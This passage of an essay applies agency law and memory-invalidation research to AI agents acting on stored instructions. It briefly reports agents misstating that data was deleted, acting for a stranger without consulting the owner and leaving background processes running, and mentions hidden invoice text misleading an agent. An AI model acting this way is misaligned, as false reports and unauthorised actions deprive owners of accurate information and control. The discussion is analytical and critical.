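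Keeping both entries prevents the loss but doesn't settle which one governs. On BEAM, a test of very large memories, Mem0 scored 88.3 for following preferences but only 35.7 for resolving contradictions, its lowest category score at the smaller of the two memory sizes. The new software also stores the agent's own statements with the same weight as the user's. If the newest entry then takes precedence, a note by the agent that "Acme invoices are fine to pay" could displace an instruction from Dana, whereas a legal agent under the Act can resign but cannot change the principal's authority.

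Some systems label how entries relate to each other. In Supermemory's documentation, a fact that "updates" an older one replaces it in search, while a fact that "extends" an older one leaves both valid. Instructions need at least one more label, for a later entry that makes an exception to an earlier one. Dana might ask to see one unusual Acme invoice in March and still want the January permission to cover the rest.

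### Recording what an instruction depends on

An AI agent could apply the event rule in four steps:

1. When the software stores an instruction, it records who gave it and which facts it depends on. For the Acme permission, these might be Dana's role, Acme's bank account and the supply contract.
2. It links each fact to a source that will show a change, such as the staff directory or the supplier file.
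3. When a fact changes, it follows the links to every instruction, note and scheduled task that rests on that fact, and marks each one as invalid or in need of a check.
4. Before acting, the agent looks at the mark and asks someone if the instruction is no longer clearly valid.

The third step matters because agents build new memories on old ones. The agent might have relied on Dana's permission to note that Acme is a trusted supplier and to schedule a monthly payment. Cancelling only the permission would leave both in place. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six existing memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a software change. The systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available for use. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) extends the tracing to plans and tool calls the agent has already made.

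*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), short for provenance-aware cascading memory invalidation, is the most direct test of spreading invalidation in this way. The system stores memories in a graph whose links show which memories support others and which decisions used them. A language model compares each new piece of evidence with the existing memories and identifies any that the evidence replaces. Fixed rules then carry the change along the links.

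Suppose the agent learns that a hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the memory this news replaces as "superseded", a claim that relied on that memory as "needs verification", and a decision based on the claim as "historical only". Unconnected memories stay active, even if their wording is similar. PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. Before answering, it also checks whether the question assumes something that is no longer true.

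Wang and colleagues built 100 cases, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. One question was about the present, one was about the past, and one contained an outdated assumption.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on outdated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Search that favours recent memories | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Model rewrites old memories | 0.63 | 0.47 |
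| Replaces facts that new evidence directly contradicts | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Links related notes | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| PACMI | 0.99 | 0.97 |

PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions and the best alternative made 29, a statistically significant difference. Favouring recent memories helped only a little. Rewriting memories was the worst method overall, mainly because it erased the answers to questions about the past.

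These results are weaker evidence about spreading invalidation than the headline suggests. Switching that feature off raised errors only from 3 to 11, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0574). Most of the gain on outdated assumptions came from the check on the question, without which those errors rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. With just six memories per case, the new evidence nearly always reached the answering model anyway. The researchers also supplied the links between memories by hand, so PACMI did not have to identify the dependencies itself.

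A November paper with the same lead author, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), addresses that omission. It describes StateGraph, which finds the links itself. For each possible link, StateGraph prompts a language model to judge whether the second memory would still hold if the first stopped being true. On 50 cases, its initial search found 62.5% of the real links. It wrongly invalidated memories at a rate of 5.2%, which rose to 19.0% without the what-if test.

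Spreading invalidation made a large difference in StateGraph's longest chains, where a change had to pass through three or more links. The score for identifying the affected memories, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms, was 75.1 out of 100 with the feature and 17.9 without it. However, the researchers wrote the cases to test this ability, and only ten had chains that long. A search that misses more than a third of the links is also a poor basis for deciding which payments to stop. When Dana gives permission, a firm would do better to ask Dana what it depends on.

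Invalidating everything connected to a changed fact would be a mistake too. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a fact were wrong after it was corrected. A conclusion survives the loss of one fact if another is enough to support it. The wrong conclusions still did harm, and removing them from memory raised accuracy on the affected questions from 0.907 to 0.996.

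Zhao and colleagues avoid exposure by first withdrawing every affected item, then restoring the ones that pass a check. That order suits permissions but not prohibitions. If a change to the record of the Birch dispute suspended the ban on paying Birch, the agent could pay Birch while the firm reviewed the ban.

### Version stamps from the systems that hold the facts

All of this depends on finding out that a fact has changed. In *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, Wu and Canedo (2026) propose that the system holding the fact should announce the change. They studied agents that store fixes for errors. For example, if a billing service rejects a request that lacks a promotional code, the agent saves the right code for next time. When the company changes its codes, the saved fix is wrong, but the agent can't tell this from its own memory.

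Their "invalidation contract" is a set of data fields that the service attaches to its responses, including a version number for each table of data the service uses. The agent stores the number beside the fix and discards the fix if a later response has a different number. The researchers ran about 9,400 trials with seven models on two services they wrote for the study, and the version check never failed. They rejected the idea of letting fixes expire after a set number of hours, because a timer "adds complexity without value" if the service already reports its changes.

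The results depended heavily on how precisely the service identified what had changed. In one version of the test, the agent discarded every fix linked to a changed table, and first-attempt success on an unrelated task fell from 66.7% to zero on four of the seven models. Success returned to 66.7% when the service identified the exact row that had changed. The firm would make an equivalent mistake if it suspended the Acme permission whenever anyone edited the supplier file, even to correct another supplier's phone number.

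Wu and Canedo also found that the service sent the details of what a fix depended on only with error messages, so the agent stopped receiving them once the fix worked. Dana's permission has the same problem, since payments that go through produce no complaint. Wu and Canedo added to every response a code that changes when the service's rules do. But if a service changes its data without changing the version number, the agent will keep the outdated fix indefinitely, because it has no independent way to find out about the change.

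### Who lists the events and who notices them

The law often deals with detection by naming a person. Some powers of attorney begin only when an event occurs, and section 109 of the Act lets the principal choose who will confirm in writing that it has. If the event is the principal's incapacity and nobody suitable has been named, a doctor or psychologist can certify an impairment, and a lawyer, judge or official can certify that the principal is missing or detained. Most of the endings in section 110 leave a record, such as a death certificate or a court filing, although the legal agent may not hear of them at once. (Section 110(d) protects people who act in good faith in the meantime.)

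A short list for Dana's two instructions might look like this:

| Event | Instruction | Could the firm's systems report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana leaves | Both | Yes, from staff records |
| Acme's bank details change | Acme permission | Yes, by comparing the invoice with the last one paid |
| The Acme contract ends | Acme permission | Only if someone entered the end date |
| New owners buy Acme | Acme permission | No, unless the firm monitors a company register or the agent reads the announcement |
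| Birch bills under a new name | Birch ban | Sometimes, if the tax number or bank account is the same |
| The firm and Birch settle their dispute | Birch ban | No, unless someone records the settlement |

The first two events would have been enough to hold the September payment for review. The staff records would have flagged the permission on 30 June, and the new account number would have flagged the invoice. Detecting either event doesn't require a language model to judge what Dana would have wanted.

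The list performs worse when the change happens outside the firm or in someone's mind. The sale of Acme could go unreported for years, and so could an event nobody thought to list, such as Acme starting to bill for work it no longer does. Even when the software has kept a link to the source, a person or program has to check that source. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) reports that models limited to a few checks often relied on outdated constraints instead of checking them.

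This weakens the claim that age proves nothing. The older an instruction is, the more likely it is that something has changed without anyone noticing, though age alone does not show that a particular instruction is out of date. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month of a change that makes the Acme permission unwanted. Without any way to detect such changes, the chance that one has gone unnoticed is about 21% after one year and 52% after three. If the event list catches three-quarters of them, the monthly chance of an undetected change falls to 0.5%, and the chances after one and three years fall to about 6% and 16%.

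With that list, the permission would take about four years to become as risky as it would otherwise become in one. The firm could therefore set a much later end date, but it would still have a reason to set one. The calculation also treats every change as equally harmful, but those the firm's systems miss may do the most harm.

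## The view that the agent should follow what the principal wants now

Suppose Acme's September invoice shows the usual bank account but charges $1,900 for "consulting", when every earlier invoice was for maintenance. Dana's permission has no end date, and nobody thought to list a new invoice description as an event that would end it, so its wording still covers the invoice. But an agent that reads the invoice could see that Dana would probably want to know about the change. On the third view, that is reason enough to stop, because an old instruction is only evidence of what the principal wants, and the agent has to judge what the principal wants at the time it acts.

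### Reading an old instruction when the time comes to act

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the Restatement (Third). In *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014), DeMott argues that a legal agent must read instructions in light of the principal's wishes, as the agent reasonably understands them when it acts. "Fiduciary" means that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. For example, a loyal buyer told to order coal for a house every month would stop once the house had switched to gas.

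Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement supports this reading because its test is what the agent believes when it acts. Under section 3.09(2), the rule on changed circumstances, authority ends once the agent should see that the principal would no longer agree.

Second thoughts about a bad instruction don't meet this test, because something has to happen first. The agent also can't keep its authority by failing to think about what it has learned. A buyer who hears that the shop has closed for good loses the authority to buy stock for it, even if she honestly didn't realize it. Since the test is what the principal *would* accept, authority can end before the principal has thought about the matter.

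The two sections may give different answers if circumstances change back. Suppose a hotel tells its buyer to order salmon every week, and the price triples in May but returns to normal by June. Section 2.01 applies to each order separately, so the buyer can order in June if she reasonably believes the hotel wants the fish. On a strict reading of section 3.09(2), her authority ended in May and she needs a new instruction. Software can avoid the problem by suspending a doubtful instruction and keeping its text, so that someone can restore it without rewriting it.

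Section 3.09(2) ends only authority, so it does not end a ban, and it has no counterpart for bans. A ban binds a legal agent through section 8.09, which requires the agent to comply with all the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who thinks a ban no longer serves its purpose can therefore argue only about what the ban means.

### A dead horse and a passing general

One of DeMott's examples is an instruction to the agent of a menagerie: "Buy no more horses." Suppose the menagerie has six horses when the owner says this. The instruction could mean "make no further purchases" or "keep no more than six horses", and while all six are alive, both meanings require the same conduct. If one dies, the agent may buy a replacement under the second meaning but not under the first.

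The agent can't choose between them without some idea of why the owner said it. If the stable was full, the death has freed a stall. If the owner could no longer afford the feed, the death saves money that a new horse would use up. An agent who doesn't know the reason should ask, because a stall can stand empty for a few days without much harm, whereas a horse is expensive and hard to return.

DeMott's other example is a patrol that has the chance to capture a general. Suppose its orders are to watch a road, avoid contact and report back, and an enemy general drives past with a single guard. The officer who gave the orders would very likely want the general captured. There may be no time to ask, and the chance won't come again. Few cases for going beyond an instruction are stronger, but even this one is uncertain. The officer may have had a reason for avoiding contact that the patrol didn't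 know about, such as a surprise attack planned for that night.

The duty to follow the principal's current wishes can thus narrow or widen an agent's authority. Under the Restatement, changed circumstances alone can end authority, but only something the principal has communicated can create it (section 3.01). The general's arrival therefore doesn't authorise the capture, and the patrol would have to show that its orders, reasonably understood, already covered such an opportunity.

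The difference has practical reasons. If an agent wrongly refuses to pay a supplier, the supplier will complain, but money it wrongly pays may be impossible to recover. Outsiders also mostly push the agent to do more, for example by forging invoices to get the firm to pay. And an agent usually knows more about its current job than about the principal's other plans, so it sees the benefit of doing more and misses the reason for holding back.

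An agent can also do harm by narrowing its authority, for example if it quietly stops paying an insurance premium, so it should report any doubt before the payment is due. It also has to consider how its reading of an instruction changes what it may do. Reading "Buy no more horses" as a limit of six narrows the prohibition but widens the buyer's authority, so it needs the same caution as any other widening.

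### When the principal speaks again

The agent should interpret its instructions this way only when the principal hasn't addressed the new situation. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency relationship exists only if the agent acts subject to the principal's control, so a clear new instruction replaces the agent's guess about what the principal would say. Suppose Lee tells the agent in September to stop paying Acme, and the agent predicts that Lee will regret this because the contract has a late fee. The agent should mention the fee, since section 8.11 requires a legal agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want, but it must then stop paying.

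The principal's power to revoke also supports this view, because an agent can't refuse a revocation to hold the principal to an earlier decision, even if that decision was wiser.

This view is awkward for people who want protection from their own later decisions. Dana might have told the agent, "Never pay a new account on the day I ask, however urgent I say it is." An agent that always followed the latest wish would drop this rule just when Dana, or someone impersonating Dana, was demanding an urgent payment. The agent could reasonably apply the rule to a demand that was merely urgent, since the rule was meant for that case. But if Dana expressly cancelled the rule, section 8.09 would require a legal agent to obey. A firm that wants the delay to hold should build it into its payment system, so that it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets anyone's wishes.

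### Implied authority and value alignment

Instructions have gaps from the start, and the law fills them with implied authority, meaning authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares this with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values even where nobody has specified the right behaviour. Lawyers and computer scientists both face the problem that nobody can list every acceptable act in advance, so the agent needs some way to infer the rest.

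One example is an agent told to send a document overnight, spending up to $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75. If the mail has had problems recently, the agent can reasonably choose UPS, although nobody mentioned either company. It can't reasonably spend $150. A human agent who did so without authority might have to pay the extra $50.

The document goes out the same day, so its sender's wishes have little time to change. Riedl and Desai's other example, buying groceries, is closer to a stored instruction. An agent told to buy eggs may reasonably assume that it should get them at the best available price. Just after an outbreak of bird flu, that price may be very high, and the agent has to weigh it against going without a staple food. The right way to carry out the same instruction has changed. Riedl and Desai also cite a real shopping bot that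 bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

The parallel helps less with old instructions than it first appears to. Riedl and Desai say that alignment training makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request. But this training mostly teaches general standards, which they summarise as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A model can meet all three and still have no information about the firm's falling-out with Acme in July. Section 2.01 depends on what a particular principal wants at a particular time, which the agent can learn only from evidence about that principal.

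### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and it published a new version on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, had already said that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in the details themselves but carefully control the effects on the outside world.

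The October version gives memory more attention. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection on context explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. This treats a memory as evidence of a person's wishes, much as DeMott treats an instruction. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's comparison of the new text with the old, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. So an agent that has seen Dana approve four Acme invoices should not conclude that Dana approves of suppliers in general.

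Several other rules Mowshowitz describes fit the horse and the general. A model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. If it expects the person might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check. It should also check if a new opportunity comes up that the person might want, whereas the patrol would have to decide alone. It shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the act or doing it indirectly, so an agent that may not pay Birch may not ask another agent to pay him either.

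OpenAI comes closest to DeMott's problem in a passage on prediction. A model may consider how a user would respond to new information or more time to think, and may raise these points. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret.

This seems to conflict with section 3.09(2), under which authority ends once the agent has good reason to believe the principal would object. The age of the instruction explains most of the difference. Someone who tells the model to send an email now has just assented, and nothing has changed since, so the model should warn them and then comply. If the same person scheduled the email three weeks ago and has since made peace with the recipient, the old instruction is weak evidence of what they want now. Holding the email and asking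 leaves the decision with the sender, whereas rewriting it as an apology and sending that would not.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also now lets users override the rule on controlling and reporting side effects, which they previously could not. Such a waiver is reasonable for a single task. But if an agent stores it, a user who said "don't bother me with the details" during a busy week in March may have turned off the warnings for a payment in September.

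Anthropic covers approvals more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If an approval reaches Claude through another AI agent that has no authority to give it, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Authority to approve doesn't grow as it passes from one agent to the next. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, and make any approvals it records in its own memories easy to verify.

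A memory note is much like a relayed approval. When an agent in September reads "Dana approved Acme invoices under $2,000", it is reading an earlier session's account of what Dana said. The note can't give the agent more authority than Dana did, and if it leaves out the $2,000 limit, the limit still applies. To make the approval easy to verify, the note would need to quote Dana's message or link to it, and even the link would prove only what Dana wanted in January.

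These documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. One difficult case is an instruction that was right in January but may no longer be right in September.

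### The agent as judge of its own authority

A principal uses instructions to control what an agent does. If the agent's authority depends on what it believes the principal wants, the agent seems to be setting its own limits. An employee who always has a theory of what the boss "really" meant is hard to supervise, and so is a model that can justify almost any act with a plausible theory of what the principal meant.

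The law requires the agent's belief about what the principal wants to be reasonable and to rest on what the principal has communicated, so the agent's opinion doesn't settle the matter. But a court usually applies that standard after the agent has acted. The standard restrains a human agent before she acts mainly because she knows she may have to pay for a mistake. Riedl and Desai note that software faces no such penalty.

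They also describe how an agent's reading of an instruction could depart from its principal's wishes. A user asks for a phonograph for under $500, and the agent passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to oppose animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. In a second version, the company running the agent has told it to prefer certain sellers. Neither purchase breaks the $500 limit, so the user may never notice. Stored instructions make such departures easier, because the agent can explain its choice as an update. If a shopping platform profits from renewals, an agent it supplies might conclude that "keep my subscriptions going" also covers the more expensive plan that has replaced the old one.

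A better answer is that the agent may never use its own conclusions to give itself new powers. If it doubts that an old permission still holds, it asks or refrains, and if it suspects that an old prohibition no longer applies, it asks but keeps obeying. Under this rule, the patrol would lose its general. A principal who thinks such chances are worth the risk can give permission in advance, for example by letting the agent spend up to $200 on urgent repairs when nobody answers.

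This answer protects the principal only when the agent is in doubt. A model that confidently misreads an instruction, or never notices the change, has no reason to ask. A firm therefore still needs some triggers that work however confident the agent is, such as a comparison of account numbers. Experiments are needed to find out how often models notice the change.

### Acme's new bank details

The invoice that actually arrived on 15 September was for $1,900 and had a new account number. Dana didn't mention a bank account in January, probably because there was only one. Read literally, the permission covers any account printed on an invoice in Acme's name.

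Dana wanted to pay Acme for its work. Until September, paying the invoice did that, much as both meanings of "Buy no more horses" led to the same result until a horse died. Now that the account number has changed, paying the invoice may send the money to someone else. A reasonable agent would conclude that neither Dana nor the firm would agree to send $1,900 to the new account before anyone had checked it. Under section 3.09(2), the agent's authority to make this payment has ended, or is at least suspended until someone confirms the account.

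The agent could also reason that Dana wanted Acme paid on time, that this requires correct bank details, and that it therefore has implied authority to update the supplier file. That would turn permission to pay a known supplier into permission to decide who the supplier is. Each step seems like ordinary helpfulness, but a fraudster would want the agent to take all of them. Paying the old account isn't clearly safe either, because after the sale it may belong to Acme's former owners.

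Asking makes sense even if the agent is fairly confident. Suppose phoning Acme takes $15 of Lee's time, and the firm would lose the whole $1,900 if the account were fraudulent. The call is worth making unless the chance of fraud is below 15 ÷ 1,900, or about 0.8%. An invoice with a new account number doesn't give the agent enough reason to think the risk is that low.

When the agent asks Lee, it should include Dana's January permission, the sale in August, and the old and new account numbers. Lee should call a phone number the firm had on file before the change. If the agent emailed the address on the invoice instead, whoever sent the invoice could confirm the new account. While it waits, the agent can check the amount against the contract and prepare the payment, so that only the transfer depends on Lee's answer.

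## The case against using agency law for AI agents

Courts can expect a legal agent to act reasonably partly because a careless one may have to pay damages. An AI agent has no such liability, so critics conclude that rules for software should not be based on agency law. Some of their objections are hard to answer.

### Too many hands on one agent

Agency law assumes a principal who instructs and an agent who acts. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, shaping how it responds, and another may run it. A developer then adds tools, safety filters and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. The user's request comes on top of all this. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that none of these companies fills the legal agent's role alone, and that the user has no contract with most of them.

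People can have several masters too, as when a lawyer takes orders from both a firm and a client. But the firm can only tell the lawyer what to do, whereas the company that trains a model shapes how it reasons. Outsiders can also influence an AI agent more directly than they could a person. In a prompt injection, text in an email or document the agent reads acts as an instruction to it.

Suppose the agent pays an Acme invoice for $2,500. The developer's software may have dropped the $2,000 cap when it shortened a memory note, or a model update may have changed how the agent reads the note. The invoice may also have contained hidden text that misled the agent. Without the companies' internal records, the firm would struggle to show which happened.

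*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, discusses who might fill the role instead. It is almost certainly an earlier version of the other paper, since Cheong's website hosts it and the two share a diagram, the main argument and some passages. It therefore adds no independent support, but it contains some useful cases.

According to the submission, an AI system can't be the legal agent because it can't make agreements or hold property. Nor can it be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent is personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it, but an AI system has no assets, and its developer's prompts take priority over the user's. So only the company that provides the service could be the agent. For example, a literary agency that uses AI to pitch a novelist's book is the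 novelist's agent. But when an airline's AI books a customer a cheap flight, the customer is at best a third party dealing with the airline, however helpful the software is.

### Duties that depend on having something to lose

A legal agent owes its principal loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure of important facts. Cheong and colleagues argue that these duties presuppose "organic judgment and self-protective motives". A human buyer who is unsure whether an old order still stands has her own reasons to check, because she could lose her job or face a claim for damages if she gets it wrong. The law relies on this self-interest to keep her loyal. Software has no reputation, income or freedom to lose, so the same threat has no effect on it.

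As a result, a standard for judging conduct becomes "a design specification". A court can decide afterwards that a careful buyer would have phoned Acme about the new account, even if nobody had mentioned bank accounts to her. With an AI agent, on this argument, somebody has to anticipate the problem and build in the caution.

Cheong and colleagues cite several incidents from a study by Shapira and colleagues that are directly relevant to stored instructions. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Another agent recognised that it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request, then carried it out anyway. A rule requiring an agent to ask when in doubt does not help if the agent notices the doubt and goes ahead without asking. A third agent started background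 processes with no stopping condition. It described the risk correctly when asked about it in general, but left its own processes running.

The paper itself warns that such failures may look different within a year. The argument about motives would still apply to better models, because an agent that rarely errs still has nothing to lose when it does. But fear of liability is useful because it makes people careful, and its absence matters less if training or outside checks make an AI agent equally careful.

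### Agency law as a guide for designers

Kolt takes a more favourable view, but *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law only as an "analytic lens" and does not examine how courts should apply it to AI. Kolt also points out that the Restatement's comment on computer programs describes the law only "at present", and that scholars disagree about it. One way to reconcile these views is to treat agency as a spectrum, so that the case for applying the doctrine grows with the system's autonomy. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks the doctrine stops being useful when a system is highly autonomous, because it presumes that the AI system itself can bear responsibility.

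Kolt's most useful idea for old instructions is that authority is a "dynamic and iterative process" of interpretation and interaction. On this view, a permission given in January is one step in a continuing exchange, and the agent may have to check with the principal before relying on it in September.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will work on AI. Bonuses and fines don't motivate software. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has argued that if developers made an AI agent care about its own money, they would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many failures also come from incompetence, which incentives don't fix. People can't easily monitor agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and shutting one down may be costly if a business depends on it.

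That last problem is less serious for stored instructions. Kolt discusses termination, including section 3.09(2), as a way to deal with an agent that misbehaves. But most of the ways authority ends under section 3.06 don't involve misbehaviour. For example, a buyer's authority can end because their employer dies, and a firm can end the permission to pay Acme without shutting anything down.

The speed of AI agents is a more awkward problem. A human buyer may place one or two orders before she hears that her employer has died, and the law can allow for that delay. An AI agent could place hundreds in the same time, so even where a legal rule suits AI agents, the delay it allows may be too long.

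Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that Kolt measures AI against remedies designed for people and then finds those remedies inadequate. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for software that meets it. Their answer relies heavily on how programs interact. One program, the client, sends a request to another, the server, which either carries it out or rejects it. An application programming interface (API) defines which requests the server accepts. Desai and Riedl say this kind of architecture addresses several of agency law's concerns in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's discipline of a human agent.

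Critics of using agency law for AI agents are right about some limits. If the firm's payment server rejects anything over $2,000, an AI agent that has misread Dana's permission can't pay $2,500. A human buyer with the company cheque book could write the cheque, and the firm would have to recover the money afterwards. But the server can check only the data it receives, such as the amount, the payee and the date. A $1,900 invoice for "consulting" with Acme's usual bank details would pass all three checks.

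Desai and Riedl accept that architecture leaves gaps. They find that computer science's theory of agents lacks the legal duties governing loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add those duties to alignment training.

### Liability, duties and endings

None of these writers thinks an AI system is a legal agent today. They disagree partly because they want agency law to serve different purposes.

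Critics have a good case against using agency law to decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, and courts decide that scope partly by asking whether the employee was pursuing personal ends. Cheong and colleagues argue that this test doesn't translate to software. Kolt quotes Oliver on another danger, that an operator might escape liability by controlling its AI less, since a principal's liability depends partly on control. Desai and Riedl recount that when a chatbot gave an Air Canada customer wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence.

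Agency law could also place duties on the AI system itself. The objections about motives and judgment are strongest against this use of the law. A duty that nobody can enforce against the system is really a design goal for the company that builds it.

Borrowing only the rules for when authority ends is more modest than borrowing agency law as a whole. A bank's computer needs no loyalty, care or fear of a lawsuit to drop a stop-payment order after six months. The objections about legal status and motives therefore don't affect end dates, and they hardly affect lists of events that end authority. The objection that a legal standard turns into a design specification doesn't affect end dates either, because an end date is already a specification.

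Sharing control of an agent between a firm and a developer does cause problems for rules borrowed from agency law about when authority ends. If the developer's software loses the ban on Birch while shortening a file, the ban disappears even though nobody entitled to lift it has done so and no rule has ended it. The firm therefore needs a record of its instructions that the developer's software can't rewrite.

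Rules that end authority when the agent has notice are harder to apply to AI agents because, as Kolt says, it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". A human buyer who hears on Monday that the shop has closed still knows it on Tuesday, but an AI agent may lose that information when its session ends, while the old permission stays in its memory file. The rule on changed circumstances depends on judgment as well as notice, so the critics' objections apply to it more strongly than to the other borrowed rules.

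### Death, resignation and fear

Some legal endings rest on facts about human beings. The table gives the nearest counterpart for an AI agent.

| Fact in the law | Nearest counterpart | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies | Someone deletes the agent's account | Yes, if nobody restores the access |
| The agent dies | The provider retires the model | Only partly, because a new model can inherit the memory |
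| The agent loses capacity | The firm suspends the account after a fault or break-in | Yes, once someone detects the problem |
| The agent resigns | The provider closes the service | Only partly, because the provider decides |
| The agent fears liability | Another system blocks the act | Only for limits that system can test |

An agent's death ends the agent's authority, partly because the principal chose that particular person. If a provider replaces a model, the new one may act on Dana's permission although Dana has never used it. Treating every upgrade as a death, however, would cancel working permissions. A better comparison is a company acting as an agent, which keeps its authority when an employee leaves because the principal appointed the company. A model upgrade should likewise leave Dana's permission in force, but the firm should check that the new model still applies the $2,000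 cap.

Deleting the agent's account is a cleaner ending, because the bank's system will block the agent whatever its memory contains. But unlike a death, deletion can be reversed: a technician could give the agent a new account a month later, and the old permission would still be in the file. Whoever deletes the account therefore also has to cancel the instructions that relied on it.

Resignation has no good counterpart for AI agents. A buyer may resign because she no longer trusts her employer or thinks the work has become risky, and her departure makes the employer look at what she was doing. A provider usually closes a service for commercial reasons unrelated to any one customer's instructions. An AI agent can decline a task, but it stays in place and may receive the same request the next day.

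An AI agent has nothing like a fear of liability, and Oliver's argument is a good reason not to build one in. A payment system can partly substitute for that fear by holding any transfer to a new account until a person confirms it.

### Stored instructions as configuration

If so many of the ways authority ends in law have to become software settings anyway, a firm could leave out the law and treat each stored instruction as a setting from the start. Dana's permission would then be like a rule about who may open a file. Access control, the part of computer security that governs who may do what, already has methods for managing such rules. Software checks the proposed action against the current policy, without anyone having to determine what the agent believes.

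In their survey of recent methods, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call the authority a user delegates for a task a "grant". They argue that information can help an agent choose within a grant without enlarging it. If a grant allows the agent to send a report to a partner's contact person, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify that person as Alice, but a request in a document to copy in Bob can't add him to the grant. Likewise, the firm's agent could learn from an email which Acme invoice is due, but the email couldn't authorise a payment to Birch.

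They also give a condition for whether software has preserved a policy: the controls must not allow anything the policy forbids. They write this as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧, where P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Suppose Dana's policy is "pay Acme if the invoice is under $2,000", but the agent's credential just allows "payments". The bank could validate the credential correctly and still send $5,000 to Birch, so the condition fails.

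*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is mainly an economic model of whether platforms or users should control automated account use. In it, an agent's authority comes from privileges the account holder already has, so the agent can never have more authority than the holder, who can limit or revoke it. But the firm's bank account stays open when Acme changes hands, so the account's status doesn't show whether the Acme permission still holds.

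Access control is a good way to enforce a decision, but it doesn't determine when an instruction that nobody has withdrawn should expire. Zhou and Zhang recognise that a valid credential doesn't prove an action is still authorised, because another agent may have used up the budget or someone may have revoked the grant. A system can check for both if it keeps the right records. But in September nobody has changed Dana's setting, so the payment complies with the policy.

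They come closer to the problem when they discuss a tool that keeps its name but starts forwarding data to an outside service. The system then has to reassess whether the old grant covers what the tool now does. Acme has also kept its name, but its owners and bank details have changed. Checking the invoice against the policy can't show whether the policy still makes sense, so somebody has to decide in advance which changes should trigger a review.

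Section 3.06 is one source of candidates for that list. Security teams could write their own list without consulting the law, and many already review permissions periodically. The legal cases add evidence of how particular rules failed in practice, such as the stop-payment orders that lapsed while the cheques could still be paid. A designer can learn from those failures without treating software as anyone's legal agent.

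## Whether an instruction carries over to a later principal

Lee gave the firm's AI agent neither the Acme permission nor the Birch ban. The firm can tell from staff records that Dana has left, but not whether either instruction should end as a result. Under agency law, that depends on whether the person who left was the principal or only someone acting for the principal.

### When the principal dies

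Under section 3.07(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the buyer's authority in the earlier example ended once the buyer had notice of the shop owner's death. The owner's children don't inherit the arrangement. If they want the buyer to keep ordering stock, they have to grant new authority, and they can set a smaller budget. They can also choose someone else.

American law used to be stricter about when a principal's death ended an agent's authority. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, a New York case from 1889, Hartwig used a power of attorney from Weber after Weber had died. The court treated the act as void, although Bridgman, who was dealing with Hartwig, didn't know about the death. Chest of Books' *By Death Of Principal*, an old textbook chapter, explains the rule by calling agency a personal relation, so that heirs "cannot claim a continuance of the agent's services". Under the second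 Restatement, death still generally ended authority even if the agent had no notice of it, according to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* The third Restatement added the notice requirement but kept the rule that death ends authority.

The personal relation matters less for an AI agent, which will work for the heirs as readily as for the owner. But another reason to end the authority is that the owner's money now belongs to the heirs, who have never said what they want bought with it.

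### Cheques that outlive the customer

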